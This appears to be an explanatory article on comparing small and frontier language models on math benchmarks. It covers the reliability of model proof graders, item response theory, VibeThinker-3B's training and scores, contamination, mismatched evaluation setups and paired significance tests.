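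For final answers, the Gemini judge's error rates correspond to an a of 0.985 and a b of 0.004, so the distortion is tiny. Proof graders are much less reliable. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems to make 48 flawed proofs with known grades. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other, giving the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point 85% of the time. No standard model grader reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best reached 0.53.

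Ospanov and colleagues also tested a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the grader used for the QED-Nano table, with the grading prompts designed for ProofBench and IMO-ProofBench. On average, it gave 1.6 points too many out of 7 with one prompt and 1.8 with the other. The errors in these proofs were unusually hard to spot, and the evaluator on Qu and colleagues' team agreed with Gemini on most of the QED-Nano proofs they both graded, finding Gemini only occasionally too generous. Still, only flawed proofs can be graded too generously, so generous grading helps weak models more than strong ones and may make small models look closer to the frontier than they are.

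Small models are even worse graders. Without long reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B gave 3.2 points too many on average, and its agreement with the known grades was barely better than chance. Training it on artificial examples of flawed proofs cut the average excess to 0.3 points and raised its agreement to 0.35, less than half the experts' level.

Averaging over many proofs hides some of these errors. Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its average grades for 14 models had a correlation with those of human experts of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. When models had to sort single proofs into four grades without a reference solution, the best was right only 54% of the time. A model grader may therefore rank models well but judge poorly whether a particular proof is correct, and a pass mark requires that judgment.

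Reviewing each proof several times, as Fang and colleagues did, can increase the chance of rejecting a correct proof. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, and the reviews are independent, only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of correct proofs pass all eight. A flawed proof whose error each review catches 60% of the time would pass all eight less than once in a thousand times. But if the same model does every review, it may miss the same error every time.

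NVIDIA's IMO entry suggests that different models can also miss the same flaws in a proof. During the contest, the system's own checkers estimated its total at about 32 points, and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards reached about the same figure. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave more credit than the human graders, who awarded one point for each.

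## A 3-billion-parameter model compared with frontier models

VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 94.3% on AIME 2026 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7%, according to the June 2026 report by Xu and colleagues at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. Gemini 3 Pro was Google's strongest model when it came out in November 2025. However, the gap between two models depends on how hard the problems are, and AIME has become easy for both, so these scores don't show that VibeThinker-3B would match Gemini 3 Pro on harder problems.

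A simple formula shows how strong the effect is. Give each model an ability a and each problem a difficulty d, and let the chance of success follow a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time. The table compares models with abilities 0 and 3.

| Difficulty | Ability 0 | Ability 3 | Gap |
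|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 1.7 points |
| −1 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 25.1 points |
| 1.5 | 18.2% | 81.8% | 63.5 points |
| 4 | 1.8% | 26.9% | 25.1 points |
| 6 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 4.5 points |

The difference in ability between the two models is the same in every row, so the stronger model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), are always about 20 times the weaker one's. But the accuracy gap in percentage points is tiny on very easy and very hard problems, and largest when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities. A real benchmark mixes difficulties, so its gap is the average of the gaps on its individual problems.

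Test designers call this approach item response theory, and they use it to estimate abilities and difficulties together from a record of who got which question right. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs and other groups used it to measure language models on the problems that at least one of the best earlier models had failed to solve.

### Gemini 3 Pro's lead over three small models

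Xu and colleagues list scores for many models on the same benchmarks. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro and three small models. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5 4B | SmolLM3 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.0% | 91.4% | 79.8% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 91.7% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| BrUMO 2025 | 98.3% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 49.2% |
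| HMMT 2025 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 73.8% | 26.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.1% | 76.4% | 48.7% | 28.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.9% | 70.2% | 76.2% | 41.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Qwen3.5 4B by 8 points on AIME 2026, 24 on HMMT 2025 and 34 on IMO-AnswerBench. The lead grows as the problems get harder, as the logistic curve predicts for two models that score near 100% on the easiest of the three. SmolLM3 scores far below 100% even there, so its gap to Gemini 3 Pro widens and then narrows. It trails by 51 points on AIME 2026, 72 on HMMT 2025 and 54 on IMO-AnswerBench.

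The curve fits the broad pattern but not the details. If each benchmark had a single difficulty, Gemini's odds of success would be the same multiple of Qwen3.5 4B's on every benchmark. The multiple is about 2 on AIME 2026, 14 on HMMT and 5 on IMO-AnswerBench. Some of this variation is noise, because odds change quickly near 100%. Gemini's 97.5% on HMMT corresponds to three wrong answers out of 120, and three more would cut the multiple from 14 to 7.

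SmolLM3 scores slightly higher on IMO-AnswerBench than on HMMT, while Gemini scores 14 points lower on IMO-AnswerBench. Explaining this requires considering the spread of difficulty within each benchmark as well as its overall level. IMO-AnswerBench has a wider spread, with some problems below olympiad level that a weak model can solve and many that a strong model can't. Its short answers may also be easier to guess.

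VibeThinker-3B is an exception among the small models. It trails Gemini by 8 points on HMMT and 7 on IMO-AnswerBench, while the slightly larger Qwen3.5 4B trails by 24 and 34. On science questions, VibeThinker-3B trails Gemini by 22 points and Qwen3.5 4B by 6.

### How Weibo's team trained it

The team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model from Alibaba, and changed only its training. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* had described an earlier version of the method, which produced VibeThinker-1.5B for $7,800. The 3-billion-parameter version went through five stages:

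1. **Writing the data.** The team collected public problems with reliable answers and rewrote them into new ones. Stronger "teacher" models solved each new problem several times, and the most common answer became the reference. The team kept several correct solutions to a problem, so that the small model would see more than one method.
2. **Imitating solutions.** The model trained on the whole collection, then on a harder part of it. The harder part contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts.
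3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practiced mathematics, then programming, then science, and earned a reward for each answer that passed a check. The method gives most weight to problems the model solves about half the time. The team dropped problems that it always or never solved, since they have little to teach it.
4. **Learning from its own best work.** The team collected correct solutions from the versions of the model saved after each subject and trained a single model on them.
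5. **Following instructions.** A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded responses that kept to a requested format or length.

During the second stage, the team selected saved versions of the model by pass@k instead of pass@1, then averaged their parameters. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces it, so a version that solves many problems occasionally is a better starting point than one that solves fewer problems reliably.

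Response length mattered in training as well as in testing. The team had trained VibeThinker-1.5B with a limit of 16,000 tokens and then 32,000. When the team tried short limits on the 3-billion-parameter model, it lost some of its ability to reason at length and never fully recovered it, so the team set the limit at 64,000 tokens from the start.

The math training ended with a phase that rewarded shorter solutions more. If a model solves a problem correctly three times, in 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, each solution would normally earn a reward of 1. Under the team's formula, they earn 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84 instead, so the model learns to prefer shorter solutions while the average reward for a correct one stays at 1. Wrong answers still earn nothing.

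The team sampled 64 answers to each contest problem and 16 to each problem in IMO-AnswerBench, and reported the average accuracy. It set no token limit beyond the model's own maximum. A program and a language model both checked the answers, whereas the tests of VibeThinker-1.5B had not combined the two. This change could account for a small part of the newer model's improvement, but hardly for the rise from 50.4% to 89.3% on HMMT 2025.

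### Why 97.1% is not a one-attempt score

Xu and colleagues also report 97.1% on AIME 2026, under the label "+ CLR". CLR stands for claim-level reliability assessment, a way of using many attempts to choose one answer. It works like this:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to the problem.
2. It picks out five claims from each solution on which the result depends, along with the final answer.
3. It tries to refute each claim and marks it as sound or unsound.
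4. Each solution gets a weight equal to the share of sound claims raised to the fifth power. Five sound claims out of five give a weight of 1, four give 0.33 and three give 0.08.
5. The weights of solutions with the same final answer are added together, and the answer with the largest total wins.

Because of the fifth power, a single failed claim greatly reduces a solution's weight. Three solutions that agree on an answer but each fail one claim have a total weight of 0.98, so one solution with a different answer and no failed claims would outweigh them.

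This is weighted majority voting. Xu and colleagues ran the procedure eight times per problem and called the average "Pass@1". That label is accurate only if the 32 solutions and all the checking count as a single attempt. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka recommends keeping the 97.1% separate from the ordinary score. The scores listed for Gemini 3 Pro and the other rivals do not include this procedure, which might also improve their results.

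The extra attempts can also use many tokens. On Hugging Face, the developers' account, WeiboAI, advised a user to allow 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for hard logic problems. At that length, 32 solutions would take 2 to 3 million tokens before any checking.

CLR closed 49% of VibeThinker-3B's shortfall from 100% on AIME 2026 and 57% on HMMT, but only 18% on IMO-AnswerBench and 9% on GPQA-Diamond. On the AIME and HMMT problems it missed without CLR, the model often had a correct solution among its attempts and could identify it. On the problems it missed in the other two benchmarks, it mostly either never found the right answer or could not identify it.

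### Reasoning in few parameters, knowledge in many

Xu and colleagues explain the difference between the mathematics and science scores with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving a contest problem requires searching, keeping track of constraints, correcting errors and combining many steps. The same few operations work on thousands of problems, so a model could store them once, in a small number of parameters. Knowing the boiling point of one compound does not help with the next, so a model needs more parameters to store more facts. If this is right, small models can match frontier models on problems with checkable answers but will stay behind on questions that depend on broad knowledge.

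The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from an even smaller model. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that the team's company, Paradigma, trained from scratch on 237 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The model scored 94.0% on AIME 2026. Outside mathematics, it may misread a request or replace it with a superficially similar mathematical task. Even within mathematics, the team reports that it is weak in formal proofs and knowledge of the research literature. The hypothesis predicts this sharp trade of general knowledge for mathematical skill.

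Other figures in Weibo's tables are harder to reconcile with the idea that knowledge needs size more than reasoning does. If that were so, enlarging a model should help most on knowledge tests. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters raised the score on IMO-AnswerBench's olympiad problems by 32 points, from 48.7% to 80.9%, and the score on GPQA-Diamond's science questions by 12 points, from 76.2% to 88.4%. The comparison is rough, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so guessing alone scores about 25%, and the larger model is closer to the maximum score there. But the odds of a correct answer, which partly adjust for that maximum, also rose by a larger factor on IMO-AnswerBench.

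Size alone does not determine how small models score on GPQA-Diamond. SmolLM3 and Qwen3.5 4B differ by about a billion parameters, but their scores differ by 34 points. VibeThinker-3B's 70.2% therefore does not establish the limit for a 3-billion-parameter model, especially since it was built from a programming model and trained mainly on mathematics and code.

Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly reply that it concerns what a small model could reach with the best training, and that Qwen3.5 4B had less training of this kind. But this makes the hypothesis difficult to test, since they can blame any low reasoning score on the training. Researchers could test it more decisively by giving models of several sizes the same intensive training and measuring how much each gains on both kinds of question.

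A narrower explanation of the same results is that a small model may have learned the methods of contest mathematics very well without acquiring a general ability to reason. Contest writers use a limited set of methods every year, such as working with remainders or counting one set in two ways. The two explanations predict similar AIME scores but different results on unfamiliar mathematics, where a general ability should still work and contest methods should often fail.

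### Three weaknesses in the comparison

Weibo's team tested only its own model. It took its rivals' scores from published reports, leaderboards and official records where these existed, and as Raschka points out, no single piece of evaluation software produced the whole table. The October 2026 tests by Vollmer, who ran every model with identical prompts and checkers, show how much this can matter:

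| Model and source of the score | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, Weibo's table | 36.7% | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| SmolLM3, Vollmer's test | 34.6% | 40.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Weibo's table | 79.8% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Vollmer's test | 64.2% | 73.3% | 33.5% |

The two sources agree closely on SmolLM3 but differ by 11 to 16 points on Qwen3.5 4B. Sampling settings or prompts may explain the difference. Truncation is an unlikely cause, since Vollmer regenerated any response that hit the token limit. With Vollmer's figures, Gemini's lead over Qwen3.5 4B would be 18 points instead of 8 on AIME 2026, and 50 instead of 34 on IMO-AnswerBench.

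The same problem affects the frontier models in the table. Weibo's team lists GPT-5 at 76.0% on IMO-AnswerBench, while Luong and colleagues, who built the benchmark, measured 65.6%. VibeThinker-3B's 76.4% is either about level with GPT-5 or about 11 points ahead, depending on which GPT-5 score applies to the setting the reader has in mind.

Contamination is another concern. Weibo's team removed training examples that shared sequences of words with the benchmarks. This catches copies but not paraphrases, so it would probably have missed the Quora post with a reworded version of the number-base question from AIME 2025. The risk is higher when a team produces its training problems by rewriting existing ones, because a rewritten contest problem can still be solved by the same method even though its wording has changed.

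Outsiders cannot check the data. When a user asked why the model introduced itself as DeepSeek, WeiboAI replied that some of the mathematics data came from open sources on the internet and could be of mixed origin. In another discussion, WeiboAI wrote that all its sources were public datasets, which the team had filtered, expanded and checked, and that it had no fixed date for releasing the recipe. Paradigma's team went further with Limite, searching for matches by text and then by meaning against every benchmark on which it reported a score.

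Raschka's third point is that the report lacks a full set of ablations, experiments that leave out one stage of training at a time to see how far the score falls. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the reinforcement learning, the synthetic problems or the final self-training. The report also omits the total computing time. These gaps don't cast doubt on the scores, but they weaken the hypothesis because the model learned from solutions written by stronger models. If most of the gain came from those solutions, the result would show that a small model can absorb a large model's reasoning, but it would reveal less about how few resources are needed to produce such reasoning without a large model to copy.

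### Outside re-runs and newer problems

Paradigma's team ran VibeThinker-3B as a competitor to its own model, so the team had no reason to inflate VibeThinker-3B's scores. Prignano and colleagues used the MathArena grading software for AIME, HMMT and Apex Shortlist (a set of hard contest problems).

| Benchmark | Weibo's score | Paradigma's re-run |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
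| HMMT, February 2025 | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | not reported | 79.0% |
| BeyondAIME | not reported | 72.0% |
| Apex Shortlist | not reported | 46.4% |
| ArXivMath, May 2026 | not reported | 29.8% |

On the three contests that both teams used, their scores are within about a point. By contrast, OpenRS3 fell from 46.7% to 29.7% on AIME 2024 in the 2025 re-tests. VibeThinker-3B's own scores are therefore reliable, and the doubt about the comparison is about the other columns of Weibo's table.

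A re-run can't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorized an answer will give it to every evaluator. Newer problems are a better test. VibeThinker-3B did no worse on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2025, although the older exam had been online a year longer. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the 2026 exam had been public for four months when the model came out. On HMMT, the model scored 9 points lower on the 2026 round than on the 2025 round, but each round has only about thirty problems, and a harder exam could easily explain the gap.

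Weibo's team tested programming on LeetCode contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, the last of them two weeks before the report. Each of the eight contests had four problems, and each model made four independent attempts at every problem. VibeThinker-3B passed all the hidden tests in 123 of 128 attempts (96.1%), compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The problems were almost certainly new to VibeThinker-3B, so the result is good evidence that its skill isn't confined to old benchmarks. It is weak evidence that the model equals GPT-5.2, because their scores differ by one attempt and both are close to the maximum. In one contest, VibeThinker-3B and seven other models each passed 12 of 16 attempts, probably because they all failed the same problem every time.

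The lower rows of the re-run table are more useful for comparing a small model with the frontier, because they leave a stronger model more room to score higher than a result of 94% does. VibeThinker-3B scored 29.8% on ArXivMath, which contains research-level questions. Its drop from AIME to ArXivMath also fits the view that contest methods account for part of its success, but research questions require more knowledge too, as Weibo's hypothesis already allows.

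### What a fair comparison needs

One team should run both models with the same prompts, software and answer checker, and give both enough tokens to finish. The developers' advice for VibeThinker-3B implies a limit of up to 100,000 tokens. Many evaluators start with a limit of 32,768, which would cut off some of its longest solutions before the answer. The number of attempts should also match, so VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% should be compared with a frontier model's one-attempt score, and its 97.1% with a score that used a similar amount of computation.

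A comparison of two models works best on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. Suppose the models differ by 1 on a logistic ability scale. On problems with a difficulty halfway between their abilities, their expected accuracy differs by 24 percentage points, or about seven problems on a thirty-problem exam. On problems 3 units easier than the weaker model's ability, it differs by 3 points, or less than one problem. An evaluator would need far more easy problems than middling ones to detect the same difference in ability.

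When only easy problems are available, models' solutions to them may still help predict performance on harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* had a judge model compare pairs of correct solutions to problems that the best earlier models had all solved, then used the judge's preferences to predict how well the solvers would do on harder problems. Across mathematics, science, programming and cybersecurity, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model equals the average of the old ones. Harder problems are still the safer choice for now. In mathematics alone, the method did no better than that assumption in three of the five half-years tested, including early 2026, and it also underestimated the first reasoning models.

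The evaluator should then compare the models problem by problem. Suppose each model answers thirty problems once. They get the same result on 25, and on the other five, model A is right four times and model B once. A's score is 10 points higher. If the models were equally good, each of the five disagreements would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven is

2 × (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 12/32 = 0.375

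The 5 is the number of ways one model can win exactly four of the five, the 1 is the single way it can win all five, and the factor of 2 allows for either model being ahead. The result is the two-sided p-value, which means that if the models were equally accurate, a lead of at least 10 points would arise by luck more than a third of the time.

If two models disagree on five problems and the same model is right on all five, the p-value is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six problems, it is 0.031. The difference between two models therefore can't be statistically significant at that threshold if they disagree on fewer than six problems, and strong models often disagree on fewer than six AIME problems. Sampling many answers per problem helps because the evaluator can then compare success rates, such as 0.9 and 0.6, on each problem instead of single results.

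The same reasoning is more conclusive on a larger set. Based on the scores in Weibo's table, VibeThinker-3B misses about 94 of the 400 problems in IMO-AnswerBench and Gemini 3 Pro misses about 68. If they share no misses, they disagree on 162 problems, split 94 to 68, and the p-value is about 0.05. If they share 40 misses, which seems more realistic because hard problems tend to be hard for both, they disagree on 82, split 54 to 28, and the p-value is below 0.01. Gemini's 7-point lead on this set is probably real, provided that the two scores come from comparable tests. On AIME 2026, Gemini trails by less than one problem, which is not evidence that VibeThinker-3B is better.

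Few reports give the data for such a calculation, but MathArena's data is public. Stanford's AIMS lab hosts Balunovic and colleagues' results for each of 1,734 items and 104 models or other test subjects. Anyone who runs a small model on the same problems with the same grading software can pair its answers with a frontier model's.

### Research problems

In October 2026 a test on research mathematics showed how much difference in ability a benchmark can miss when scores are near its maximum. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit project that tests AI on research problems, gave five systems ten problems from fields such as geometry, topology and statistics. Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and they lost points for wrong answers, so a system without a proof would do better to submit nothing. Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University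 and graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Correct solutions out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which runs on GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested directly | 7 | $36 |
| System running on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil is software that calls a model many times and checks its work. The two leading entries had each solved two fewer problems in the previous round. Every solution from the Kimi K3 system contained major errors, although the system cost about as much as ProofCouncil. The reviewers judged the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading frontier model of December 2025. That puts it at least ten months behind on this kind of work, compared with the roughly four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models across general benchmarks in May 2026.

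Even with only ten problems, the Kimi K3 system's results differ significantly from those of the other two systems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that the Kimi system did not, and the Kimi system solved none that Astra missed, so the paired p-value is 2/2⁷, or 0.016. The p-value for ProofCouncil against the Kimi system is 0.004. The difference between ProofCouncil and Astra alone is not significant (p-value of at least 0.5). The test compared whole systems, so the software around the model may explain some of the Kimi system's failure. Correctness was also only part of the grade. The reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores.

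Kimi K3 is a large model. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, has a trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many as VibeThinker-3B. In Weibo's table, Kimi K2.5 is within about 2 points of Gemini 3 Pro on all five mathematics sets. Anyone judging by those scores would have expected open-weight and closed models to do about equally well on research problems. First Proof tested no small models, so we don't know how VibeThinker-3B would do, but its AIME score is no reason to expect it to solve any of the problems when a system built on a much larger model solved none.

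The frontier models that Weibo's team chose for comparison are also no longer the newest. Gemini 3 Pro was seven months old when the VibeThinker-3B report appeared, and Google had already released Gemini 3.1 Pro. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. AIME scores had stopped distinguishing the best models before any of these three came out.
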